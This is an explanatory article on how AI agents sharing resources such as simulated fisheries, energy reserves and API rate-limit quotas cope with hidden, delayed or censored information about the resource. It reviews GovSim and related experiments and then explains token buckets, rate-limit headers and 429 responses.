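# Hidden and delayed information about shared resources used by AI agents

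## Shared resources and what their users can see

A common-pool resource is one that many users can draw on, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Fishing grounds and groundwater are textbook examples. Computing services are a newer example, and their users now include AI agents. In these programs, a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. How well such agents share a resource depends partly on what they can find out about it before they take from it.

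Much of the evidence comes from simulations, where agents can find out a great deal about the resource they share. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five language-model agents fish a simulated lake in a test bed named GovSim. Before each monthly catch, every agent reads how much fish there is; in the first month the line is "there are 100 tons of fish in the lake". An agent working for a company often gets no such report, and its first sign of a limit is that an outside service refuses its request.

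The usual definition of a common-pool resource comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). The resource must be large enough that keeping people out is costly, though possible, and whatever one user withdraws is no longer available to the others. Her examples include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers.

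The second half of that definition fits a quota better than the first does. A quota is a limit that a provider sets on requests, tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) or spending over a period, and the provider can easily shut a customer out. But OpenAI's limits apply per organization and per project, not per user, according to *Rate limits*, a page in its developer documentation. Ten agents working on one project therefore share one allowance, which is a commons among them because none can keep the others out.

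### Stocks that regrow and capacity that renews

Stock is the amount of a resource present at a given time. It may regrow, by an amount that depends on how much the users leave behind. GovSim's lake has a simple growth rule: whatever remains at the end of the month doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

The sustainable take is the largest total draw that leaves a regrowing stock no smaller at the next round. Write $S(t)$ for the stock in month $t$ and $g$ for the growth multiplier. In this notation the definition that Piatti and colleagues use is

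$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(S(t) - x) \ge S(t)\}$$

With $g = 2$, the safe total take is half of whatever is in the lake. A full lake supports a total take of 50 tons, or 10 for each of five fishers, but a lake of 60 tons supports only 30. If the five still take their customary 10 each at 60 tons, they leave 10, which double to 20, so a month later the whole lake holds less than half of their usual total catch. The safe amount depends on $S(t)$, so a fisher who doesn't know $S(t)$ can't compute it.

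A stock is overused when its users together take more than the sustainable amount. Restraint means taking less now than one could, so that the resource can serve its users later or others now. Fisheries managers distinguish overuse from the damage it causes. In *Status of Stocks 2023*, an overview by the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, "overfishing" means a harvest rate above the one that produces the largest long-term average catch, and "overfished" means a population that is already too small. A stock can stay overfished after overfishing has stopped, so users can't tell from a low population alone whether they are taking too much today.

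Doubling is a convenient growth rule, but other simulations use a more realistic curve. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) models a shared energy reserve with logistic growth, the standard form in fisheries biology. Growth per round is $rS(1 - S/K)$, where $S$ is the current stock, $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the most that the resource can hold. Growth is slow when the stock is nearly gone or nearly full, and fastest at $S = K/2$. Below that midpoint, each extra unit taken also lowers the growth that would have replaced it, so overuse now leaves less for users later.

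Capacity, the amount of work or requests a service can handle in a period, works differently because it returns in full each period, regardless of earlier use. If users send $D$ requests to a service with capacity $C$, it completes $\min(D, C)$. Overuse here means $D > C$, and it immediately causes refusals and repeated attempts. Underuse is also a loss, because unused capacity cannot be saved for later periods.

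Jobs can be refused while capacity sits idle in the same round. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 language-model agents each tried to get one job through either of two simulated servers. When both servers are working, the larger can complete six jobs a round and the smaller two. If nine jobs are outstanding and all go to the larger server, it completes six and refuses three while the smaller one is idle. If two of the nine had gone to the smaller server, eight would have been completed.

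The two kinds of resource overlap more than these definitions suggest. A full lake loses potential growth much as an idle server loses computing time. If the fishers take 30 tons out of 100, the remaining 70 could double to 140 but stop at the ceiling of 100. The lake would also have returned to 100 after a catch of 50, so the fishers gave up 20 tons without leaving any more fish for later. Conversely, a monthly spending limit renews like a capacity, but within the month it behaves like a stock that doesn't regrow. An agent that spends it all in the first week leaves nothing for the rest of the month.

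Blomquist, Schlager and Tang (1991), in *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*, made a related distinction between resources with storage, where users can save what they leave for later, and resources without it, where they expected users to reject limits and follow a policy of "use it or lose it". They put fisheries in the group without storage. This makes sense from the point of view of a single boat, though it looks odd next to the lake. The fish the boat leaves behind will still be there next month, but other boats may catch them first. Leaving fish benefits a fisher only if the others hold back too, and a fisher often can't see whether they do.

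### What can go wrong with a report

An agent has full observation when it reads the resource's state $S(t)$ exactly before it acts. It has partial observation when it sees only part of the state, or a noisy or aggregated version of it. The report an agent has when it acts in round $t$ is denoted $y(t)$, and it can differ from $S(t)$ in four ways.

The first is noise, where $y(t) = S(t) + \varepsilon(t)$ and $\varepsilon$ is an error that the reader can't separate from the real value $S$. A car's fuel gauge has this problem on a hilly road.

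Delay is the time between a state of the resource and the moment an agent can act on a report of it. With a delay of $d$ rounds, the report available in round $t$ is $y(t) = S(t-d)$. For example, a driver may hear an accurate radio report of a traffic jam that has since cleared. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, $d$ was 2. The larger server was out of service at the start and came back in round 2, but the agents who chose in rounds 2 and 3 read reports from rounds 0 and 1, which still showed its capacity as zero. Unfinished jobs expired before round 4, so no agent read an official report of the recovery in time to use it.

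An agent that has a resource to itself can work around a fixed delay by estimating the present state from the last state it saw and what it has done since. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) formalizes this by combining the old observation and the agent's own recent actions into its working state. This isn't enough when the resource is shared, because the agent also needs to know what the others did. Suppose one of five fishers last saw the lake a month ago, at 100 tons, and remembers taking 10. From that alone, it can't tell whether the lake now holds 100 tons or 20. The lake holds 100 if the other four took 10 each, leaving 50 to breed, and 20 if they took 20 each, leaving only 10.

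A report may also combine different users' consumption. If agent $i$ draws $x_i(t)$, an aggregated report gives only the total, $y(t) = \sum_i x_i(t)$. In a block of flats with a single water meter, for example, the bill shows that somebody left a tap running but not who.

Last, a censored signal, such as a refusal, appears only past a limit and doesn't show how close the limit was beforehand. In symbols, $y(t)$ is "refused" if total demand exceeds $C$, and otherwise the agent learns only that it got through. Similarly, a driver let into a car park with a barrier but no counter knows that there was at least one free space, but not whether there was one or three hundred.

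Real reports combine these defects. A refusal from an overloaded server is a censored signal of many users' total demand, and it is slightly out of date by the time an agent has read it and decided what to do.

### Amount, response and other users

So far, only the amount of the resource has been hidden. Users may also not know how the resource responds to use, such as how fast it regrows or what happens to a server as it fills up. They may not know what the other users are doing, either. Measuring the stock more accurately would not reveal either of these.

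GovSim's prompts fully specify how the lake responds to fishing. They give the growth rule and a worked example, in which fishers take 30 tons from a lake of 90 and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. They also state that each fisher's catch will become public after the harvest. When choosing how much to catch, a fisher lacks only the amounts the other four are about to take. The agents studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have less information, since they never learn one another's past contributions or withdrawals.

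Outside simulations, users have to work out for themselves how a resource responds to their use. Ostrom gives the example of a farmer at the head of an irrigation canal who takes less water. Nobody can tell by looking at the canal whether the farmers downstream will gain a lot from this or whether the excess would have reached them anyway, in which case the sacrifice adds nothing to the total. She thought that users can reduce such ignorance through research and trial and error, although this takes effort. She thought they would remain uncertain about what other users will choose even after they know the resource well.

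Overuse is not always selfish, because users may not know how a resource responds to use. They can agree on a limit, keep to it, and still run the resource down if they set the limit too high. *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, a study of how people use common-pool resources, makes this point in its title.

Experimenters use a coarser split between environmental uncertainty, which is about the features of the dilemma, and social uncertainty, which is about what others will decide. According to *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, several studies with people found that both kinds lower willingness to cooperate, and some found that feedback on what the others did last time can raise it again.

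The unknowns also make each other harder to resolve. Blomquist and colleagues point out that when catches fall, fishers can't readily tell a bad year from a lasting decline, or their own overfishing from a shift in migration. The same paper examined 37 groups of inshore fishers around the world. Twenty-seven had made rules for their fishing grounds, and none of those rules capped the amount of fish caught, though four groups set a minimum size. The paper's explanation is that people make rules about what they can observe, such as who fishes where, and not about the stock, which they can't observe. That seems plausible, but a catch limit is also harder to enforce than a rule about where boats can fish, and case studies can't separate those two reasons.

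### How a state reaches a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot observe a resource directly. It receives information about the resource's state either in the prompt, which is the text the surrounding program gives it before each decision, or in a tool's reply, which is the text returned after the model asks the program to do something, such as send a request to a server.

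GovSim puts the state of the resource in the prompt, along with the rules and a question about how many tons to catch. The tonnage appears in a dated memory. Other test beds pass the state as structured data. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), several agents share a budget, and each sees only a fragment of it. For example, one agent might see a budget of 80 when the true total is 200. A task on its list that costs 100 would look unaffordable until the agents added up their fragments in conversation.

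A model sees only the parts of a tool's reply that the program between it and the service passes on. OpenAI can include the number of remaining requests and tokens in each response's headers, which are lines of data sent with the reply. A program that forwards only the body of the reply drops those numbers. OpenAI's official client libraries also retry many refused requests automatically. When a retry succeeds, the model may see only that the call took longer than usual. Any number that does reach the model stays unchanged in its context while other users continue to draw on the shared resource.

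The table sets the simulated lake beside three resources that deployed agents use.

| Resource | True state | What the agent sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fishery (GovSim) | Tons of fish in the lake | The exact tonnage; every fisher's catch | Tonnage before each choice; catches after the harvest |
| API quota | Requests and tokens left to the whole organization or project | Sometimes the remainder and the time to reset; otherwise a refusal (status code 429) | With the reply to its own request |
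| Web server | Load from all users, and the room left | A normal reply, a slow one or a refusal | After it has sent a request |
| Sealed-bid auction | Everyone's bids, and the lowest bid that would win | Whether its own bid won; sometimes the price | After the auction has closed |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The table includes the auction because the lots on sale in a round are a kind of capacity. Once one bidder wins an advertising slot, the others can't have it. Bidders also can't watch the rule that clears the sale being applied.

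The fishery is the only row in which the agent reads the state before it has to act, and real fishing crews don't have this advantage. NOAA's scientists have to estimate real fish stocks from landings, surveys and biological studies, and the agency posts the results once a quarter, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Fishery Stock Status Updates*. A crew at sea therefore works from a noisy, outdated estimate.

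## What simulated commons show their agents

GovSim gives its fishing agents a lot of information about their lake, so their performance is a baseline for judging agents that have less. That baseline is mixed, because many groups of agents have emptied a shared stock even when they were told its exact size.

### One month on the lake

Five copies of the same language model play the fishers, who have names such as John and Kate. At the start of each month the program gives every fisher the rules, its memories of earlier months and the current tonnage. According to the rules, a ton of fish earns $1,000 and each fisher wants the highest income "in the long run over many months". The rules don't include a final month, although Piatti and colleagues end the simulation after 12 months.

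Each fisher then names a catch between 0 and 100 tons without seeing what the others have chosen. If the five together ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time, until nothing is left.

After the harvest, a "mayor" reads out what each fisher caught, and the five discuss it in a group chat. They can complain about a large catch or propose a limit for next month, but nothing forces anyone to follow the limit. Each fisher writes down what to remember, the remaining fish double, and the next month begins.

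Even without the mayor, a fisher could usually work out how much the group had taken. If $S(t)$ is the stock and $X(t)$ the total catch, the lake next month holds $S(t+1) = 2(S(t) - X(t))$, so

$$X(t) = S(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(t+1)$$

In GovSim, the fish left in the lake double each month, up to a cap of 100 tons, so agents can usually work out the total catch from the change in stock. If the lake goes from 100 tons to 60, the fishers took 70. The calculation fails only at the cap. If the lake is full two months in a row, agents can tell only that the catch was 50 tons or less. The mayor also reports how much each fisher took. GovSim has a setting that switches this report off, but Piatti and colleagues left it on for their benchmark.

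### Full information and empty lakes

The benchmark dates from 2024 and covers models of that time. Besides the lake, it has a pasture and a river that factories pollute, both of which use the same arithmetic as the lake. Each model played each version five times, and a run counted as a survival if the stock stayed above 5 units for all 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, survived 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus survived seven and GPT-4-turbo six. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never survived a full year.

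The worst groups, whose agents ran on the small open model Llama-3-8B, used up every resource in the first month and earned an average of 20 units per agent. Taking 10 units a month for a year would have earned each agent 120. The agents overharvested even though they had the exact stock, the growth rule and a worked example.

Piatti and colleagues think most models fail because they can't work out how greedy choices will later affect the group. To test this, they gave single models short problems about the same resources. When a model had to choose a harvest with no group to talk to, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also kept the resource alive for longer ($R^2 = 0.92$). Larger models tend to be better at most things, though, so even this strong correlation doesn't prove that this particular skill preserves the resource.

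Overuse also rose by 22% when the researchers removed the discussion phase for the four most successful models. In most conversations the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable take, and a tonnage figure alone doesn't give them such an agreement.

The most effective change was one sentence that Piatti and colleagues added to each agent's memory, warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The warning is based on universalization, a test from moral philosophy in which a person considers what would happen if everybody did what they are about to do. Average survival rose by four months.

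The paper is unclear about which amount the warning used. The text defines it as the sustainable take for the whole group, which is 50 tons for a full lake, but the printed prompts for the pasture and the river use 10, which is one agent's share. The warning is useful only with one agent's share, because five fishers who each treated 50 tons as safe would ask for 250 tons in total.

So the sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives the agent the answer to a calculation. A replication suggests that this answer explains at least part of the sentence's effect. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery three times per model with and without the sentence. GPT-4o survived all 12 months either way. Without the sentence, its fishers were too cautious and caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120.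 With it, they caught 116. Learning that 10 tons is safe could easily make a cautious fisher take more, whereas a purely moral appeal to think of others should not.

Giving agents the same number also prevented collapse in some groups that had been taking too much. GPT-4o-mini's fishers caught 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. After the researchers added the sentence, they caught the full 120 tons each over 12 months. GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models also went from early collapse to full survival. The two Llama-2 models still failed in the first month, so some agents couldn't use the sustainable take even when they were given it.

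Curvo and colleagues otherwise found much the same pattern on the lake as the original did. GPT-4-turbo and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, survived every run without help, and DeepSeek-V3 took almost exactly the sustainable amount throughout. The headline figure of 53.3% understates how well the best models of 2024 could manage the fishery, because it averages in the pasture and the river, where models generally did worse. However, three runs per model is a small sample.

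Some runs mixed models in one group. A single GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 fishers took too much in the first month, before anyone could talk, but cut back after the others objected, and the group survived. If one fisher takes 20 tons and four take 10 each, the lake starts the next month at 80 tons, and everyone's safe share drops from 10 tons to 8. The DeepSeek-V3 fishers could see the lower tonnage and took less when they needed to. With two GPT-4o-minis in the group, one run in three survived, and with three, none did.

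The replication's most surprising result came from a new version in which the agents share a house and have to remove rubbish before it makes the place unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe the mathematics as equivalent to the fishery's, yet eight of 11 models survived in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which agents in the fishery never did. The researchers suggest that models have picked up human habits of sharing chores, or something like people's greater willingness to act to avoid a loss. Either way, the difference can't come from what the agents knew about the amount of the resource.

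### An energy reserve with a visible level

GovSim's fishers can talk, see one another's catches and read how the stock grows. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested agents that had much less information but could still see the stock, in this case a shared energy reserve. Each run used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

The agents are households that both produce and use electricity. By day, each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can store in its own battery or contribute to the reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that. It can ask the reserve for whatever its battery doesn't cover. If the reserve can't meet all the requests, each household gets the same fraction of what it asked for and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

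Over a full round, the four households together are 11 kWh short. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30, where logistic growth is fastest. At that level it replaces $rK/4$ per round, where $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ the capacity. The researchers changed only $r$, to set this peak replacement at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The ratio of demand to peak replacement, which they call $\rho$, was therefore 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. Above 1.0, the households can't all draw what they need every night without running the reserve down.

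Each agent sees its own meter readings, the reserve's level, the next expected inflow of energy, and the reserve's "health", which shows how much capacity heavy use has worn away. The agent doesn't see how much the others draw, how many rounds remain or which reserve level gives the fastest growth. Its instructions are to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The prompt includes a warning that heavy draws reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate.

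The agents also have no record of earlier rounds. An agent that reads "20 kWh" knows the exact level of the reserve but can't tell from that whether it is draining or recovering. A GovSim fisher who reads "60 tons", by contrast, may remember that there were 100 last month.

To measure overuse, the researchers calculated a reserve gap for each run of $T$ = 24 rounds:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\max(0,\; S^*_t - S_t)}{S^*_t}$$

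Here $S_t$ is the reserve at the end of the night and $S^*_t$ is half of its current capacity, where growth is fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night. Each cell in the table is the average of ten runs. The last column is for the same scarcest condition, but with the models set to reason for longer.

| Model | $\rho$ = 0.8 | $\rho$ = 1.0 | $\rho$ = 1.1 | $\rho$ = 1.2 | $\rho$ = 1.2, high effort |
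|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as replacement could match demand, and all three overused it once demand was higher. At $\rho = 1.2$, the reserve nearly ran out in 29 of the 30 low-effort runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. The same households then had to buy energy from the grid, with over 93% of that energy bought in the second half of the run. When the researchers restored fast growth and raised demand to keep $\rho$ at 1.2, the gaps were even larger, at 0.63 or more for every model, so slow growth wasn't the cause.

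Modest restraint would have avoided this. At $\rho = 1.2$, demand exceeds peak replacement by 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh per household, and each household could switch off 3 kWh. Cutting about a sixth of that flexible use, plus a little more to allow for wear, would have kept the reserve near its starting level.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this with a "social planner", a calculation that picks one policy for all four households to get the best service for the group over time. The planner's reserve gap was zero at every level of scarcity. They also calculated what would happen if each household looked after only its own service. The result depended on $\gamma$, the weight a household puts on the next round relative to the present one. At $\gamma = 0.95$, even these households preserved the reserve. At $\gamma = 0.90$, they drained it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the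 two scarce conditions, close to Grok's.

The weights of all present and future rounds add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.90$. The model groups therefore behaved roughly like selfish planners who look half as far ahead as they would need to. The researchers don't claim that the models discount the future this way, and point out that poor planning, failure to coordinate and a partial understanding of how the reserve renews would all look the same in the data.

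That last possibility deserves more weight than it gets, because the prompt describes renewal rather badly. In the scarcest condition, a full-health reserve gains 9.2 kWh in a day when it holds 30 kWh, but only 5.1 when it holds 10. Yet according to the prompt, more energy flows in "when the reserve has room" and none when it is full, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a nearly empty reserve refills fastest. The agent sees the expected inflow each round, but it has no earlier figure to compare it with. The planner works with the exact equations, so its success shows that the reserve could be saved, but not that an agent could have worked out how from what it read.

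The high-effort runs suggest that the prompt wasn't the only problem. Gemini received the same text and numbers as at low effort, but more reasoning cut its gap from 0.455 to 0.102, so the information it had was enough for much better management. GPT and Grok didn't improve, and their small changes could be due to chance. Even Gemini's average reserve fell at some point below the level at which it grows fastest.

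Seeing the stock isn't enough to make agents restrain themselves, because they still have to work out how much they can safely take. That requires a growth rule, some arithmetic and a guess about what the others will do. Universalization helped on the lake by giving agents the result of those steps. Neither study ran the same resource with the stock hidden, so neither shows how much worse the agents would have done without that information.

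### What other sandboxes leave out

One GovSim experiment gives a single agent less information than the rest. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer without any information about what had happened before. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. But they also prompted the newcomer to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others, so the drop could be due to that instruction, the missing information or both.

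Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to hide information from agents more thoroughly in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They suspected that language models told exactly how actions lead to rewards may just repeat strategies from their training data. Their ten villagers share a lake but get no formula for their earnings. Each chooses a fishing effort $e$ between 0 and 1, and the program calculates the catch as $h = \alpha e R$, where $R$ is the stock and $\alpha$ is a constant. Villagers must eat a fixed amount each round and die if their savings run out. They can punish one another, and they vote on a shared fishing policy.

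It isn't entirely clear whether the villagers know how many fish there are. The paper's formal model includes the fish stock, $R$, in what each agent observes, but the printed prompts don't give its value. The villagers see everyone's effort and total earnings. Since $h/e = \alpha R$, the catch per unit of effort falls in proportion to the stock, and fisheries scientists use the same ratio to track fish they can't count. A villager who compared earnings from one round to the next could notice that the same effort was bringing in less.

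The villagers' proposed policies suggest that some learned from experience. On a fast-growing lake, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, reasoning that this would keep the lake at its maximum. By round 10 they were proposing an effort of 0.6. GPT-4o agents started from the same mistake but took until round 30 to reach that level. The DeepSeek-R1 villages often lasted close to the 50-round limit, and the GPT-4o villages lasted about 30 rounds. However, the researchers selected these policies as examples, and a village's survival time also ends when the first villager starves, so some villages failed because they fished too little.

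Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Villages that could vote on a policy but not learn from their neighbours' success lasted an average of 27 rounds, compared with 16 for villages that could do neither. A vote gives everyone the same policy to follow, though it reveals nothing new about the lake. The researchers never ran the villages with the payoff formula included, so their results show how agents cope without it, but not how much its absence harms them.

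The shared-budget test bed divides information between agents, which is a milder restriction than hiding it from all of them because they can recover the total by talking. API users who all lack the same figure can't recover it this way.

In a third type of sandbox, the hidden facts are the resource's capacity and the number of users. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents decide each round whether to try to use a resource with room for $C$ of them, where $C$ ranged from 1 to 6. An agent gains a point if it tries and there is room, or if it stays away and there isn't, and otherwise loses one. This is close to the El Farol problem from economics, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded. The models have only 124 to 410 million parameters because Johnson is interested in devices that have to run a model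 locally.

These agents don't reason about the resource in words. A model receives a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4,", which records how many agents tried in recent rounds, and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. The surrounding program adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to $C$. The sum, $p_{\text{LLM}}$, is the chance of there being room according to the model's prediction. The program then calculates

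$$p_{\text{eff}} = p\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

and the agent tries with probability $p_{\text{eff}}$. The number $p$ is the agent's disposition: at 1 it follows the prediction, and at 0 it does the opposite. In the more elaborate versions, agents adjust $p$ according to their results, and in the most elaborate they also form groups with others like them.

Johnson describes the agents as not knowing the capacity $C$, which is true of the language models. But the program uses $C$ to turn each prediction into a decision. An agent that didn't know $C$ couldn't tell whether a forecast of three users would exceed it.

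The simplest version relies even more directly on hidden facts. Each agent ignores predictions and tries to use the resource with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the number of agents the resource has room for and $N$ is the total number of agents. When the resource had room for less than about half of the agents, this rule caused the least overload of any version. With room for one agent out of seven, the binomial formula gives an overload in about 26% of rounds, while the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5%.

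Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents can make scarcity worse, because adaptive agents form blocs that act together, whereas coin flips are independent. This explanation is plausible, especially as the elaborate agents also benefited from $C$. But the coin works so well only because somebody set its odds using both the capacity and the number of users, so that average demand exactly equals capacity. The result is evidence for a simple rule with good information, and an agent facing an unfamiliar server has no way to set the coin. The coin also wastes capacity, which the overload score does not measure. In the same example, nobody tries in about 34% of rounds. When there was room for more than half of the agents, the adaptive versions did better and almost never caused an overload.

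The table compares what agents can see in the four sandboxes that report it in most detail.

| Sandbox | Stock or capacity | How the resource responds | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Exact stock | Full rule and a worked example | Each agent's catch, after the harvest |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Exact stock, health and next inflow | A partial description in words | Nothing |
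| Gupta and colleagues | No figure in the printed prompts | Nothing | Each agent's effort and total earnings |
| Johnson | Hidden from the model but used by the program | Capacity is fixed | Total number of attempts in recent rounds |

These sandboxes differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show how much any one piece of information helps. A test would need to keep the agents and the resource the same and change only the report, and none of the four does this for the stock or capacity. None compares an exact figure with a noisy one or a current figure with an old one, and none has agents learn of a limit only when they hit it. Ezaki and colleagues' servers have late reports, but their capacity renews every round, so misjudging it doesn't leave less for the next round. GovSim has a stock that regrows, and testing noisy or old figures there would take only small changes,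 such as adding an error to the monthly tonnage or showing last month's figure.

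## Quotas and throttling signals seen by an agent

Experimenters choose what agents can see in a simulated commons, but when an agent uses a commercial API, the provider and the agent's own software determine what it sees. Providers send information with their replies, often including the customer's remaining quota, but much of it may never reach the model. None of it shows what other agents on the same account are about to do.

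### One request, there and back

The program that runs an agent sends a request over HTTP with a key that identifies the customer's organization. The provider checks how much of that organization's quota is left. If there is enough, the provider processes the request and sends back a success code, some headers and the answer. Otherwise it usually sends back status code 429 and an error message. The program then determines how much of this the model sees.

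Sometimes no model is running to receive a throttling signal. Many agents use a language model that runs on a provider's computers, so the agent's program has to send a request for each of the model's steps. If the provider refuses the request, the model doesn't run, and only the program can decide whether to wait. The model can respond to a refusal directly only if it is already running and the refusal came from a tool it called, such as a search service.

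### Token buckets

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits to use the service, so "permits" is a clearer word for them here. The bucket holds up to $B$ permits and gains $r$ per second until it is full. A request that costs $c$ permits goes through if the bucket holds at least $c$, and the provider then removes them. If the bucket holds $b(t)$ permits and nobody sends anything for $\tau$ seconds, it will hold

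$$b(t+\tau) = \min(B,\; b(t) + r\tau)$$

The bucket size $B$ limits bursts, and the refill rate $r$ limits long-run use. Over $T$ seconds, the users together can take at most $B + rT$ permits.

A published limit may give only the rate $r$ and omit the bucket size $B$. Anthropic warns customers that it might enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* contains the same warning. Both ways of stating the limit give $r = 1$ request per second. If $B = 60$, an agent with a full bucket can send 60 requests at once and the provider accepts all of them. If $B = 1$, the provider refuses 59 of them, although the agent has kept to the published limit.

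Like GovSim's lake, a token bucket refills, but it does so at the same speed however empty it is. Agents that drain it have to wait, but they don't reduce the later supply. Monthly spending caps are harsher because an organization that reaches its cap must obtain a higher limit or wait until the next month. The lowest cap that Anthropic publishes is $500.

Providers also limit several things at once. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's lowest published limits are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute, where "tokens" now means word fragments. An agent that resends a 50,000-token history with every request would reach the input limit after 40 requests, which is 1% of its request limit. But Anthropic doesn't count input read from its cache of earlier prompts toward the input limit. If 80% of each prompt came from the cache, the same agent could send 200 requests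 per minute.

The same request can use different amounts of a token limit, depending on the provider and the program's settings. OpenAI estimates a request's tokens from its length, compares this with the maximum answer length that the program has set, and counts the larger number. A program that allows an answer of 30,000 tokens and receives 500 still uses 30,000 of its limit. Anthropic counts only the output tokens that the model produces. A model that sees its prompt but not these settings can't calculate how much of the limit its next request will use.

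Agents may also share a pool without realizing it. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8 share one combined limit, so an agent that switches from Opus 4.8 to 4.7 after hitting the limit is still drawing on the exhausted pool. Customers can divide their organization into workspaces and cap each one, but the organization's limit still applies. If that limit is 40,000 input tokens per minute, two workspaces with caps of 30,000 can both try to use 25,000 and have requests refused, even though each is within its cap.

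### The numbers in a reply

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines status code 429 to mean that a user has sent too many requests in a given time. The response should explain the problem and may include a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. Each server decides how to identify a user and count requests. A server under attack can drop the connection instead of sending a 429.

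*HTTP Semantics*, a core standard that the RFC Editor announced in 2022, defines the Retry-After header, which can contain either a number of seconds or a date. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues APIs, lists 229 providers that declare the header and describes it as easily the most widely adopted signal of its kind. After a 429 (Too Many Requests) response, the header only indicates when to retry. To avoid the 429, a client needs to know beforehand how much of its quota is left, and servers still have no standard way to report this.

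The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a standard for rate-limit headers since 2020. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes two headers. RateLimit-Policy gives the rule, such as 100 requests per 60 seconds, and RateLimit gives the current state. For example, `RateLimit: "default";r=50;t=30` means the client has 50 units left and should use no more than that in the next 30 seconds.

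The draft has progressed slowly. According to the IETF's history, it expired in December 2023 and again in September 2025 before new versions replaced it. In January 2026 Lucas Pardue, in an early review for the IETF, judged version 10 "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems, though he thought the design seemed sound. Version 11 appeared on 23 May 2026 and expires on 24 November. It is still a working-group draft, and the group's document list doesn't show it in last call, the group's final round of comments.

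In the meantime, providers use their own headers, which differ in ways that matter to a program reading them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Polli and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Requests and tokens; sometimes a project's tokens | Requests, and input, output and total tokens | Optional, with its time window |
| Remainder | Requests and tokens left | Tokens to the nearest thousand | Units left, which the server may lower |
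| Reset | Time until the limit is back to its initial state | Date and time when the limit is full again | Seconds for which the remainder has to last |

A bucket's reset time is easy to mistake for the earliest time a request can go through. Suppose an empty bucket can hold 60 permits and gains one per second. It will reset to full in a minute, but a single request could go through after one second. A program that waits for the reset needlessly delays that request by 59 seconds.

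The remainder may also be out of date when it arrives. Polli and colleagues explain that servers usually check the quota before creating a response. They considered letting servers put the figure at the end of the response, which would make it more current when responses are slow, but decided against this because it added complexity. If a language model takes a minute to write its answer, a figure sent at the start is a minute old when the agent reads the end.

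### What a 429 can mean

A program that receives a 429 status code has to read the error code in the body of the reply to learn whether waiting will help. The format of that error code varies between providers.

| Reason for the refusal | Signal | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests or tokens in a short time | 429, sometimes with Retry-After | Yes |
| Use grew too quickly | 429 with `slow_down` (OpenAI) or `ramp_limit_exceeded` (Anthropic) | Yes, if use then grows gradually |
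| Prepaid balance is empty | 429 with `credit_balance_exhausted` (OpenAI) | No |
| Monthly spending cap reached | 429 with `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` (OpenAI) or `enforced_spend_limit_reached` (Anthropic) | Only until the monthly reset |

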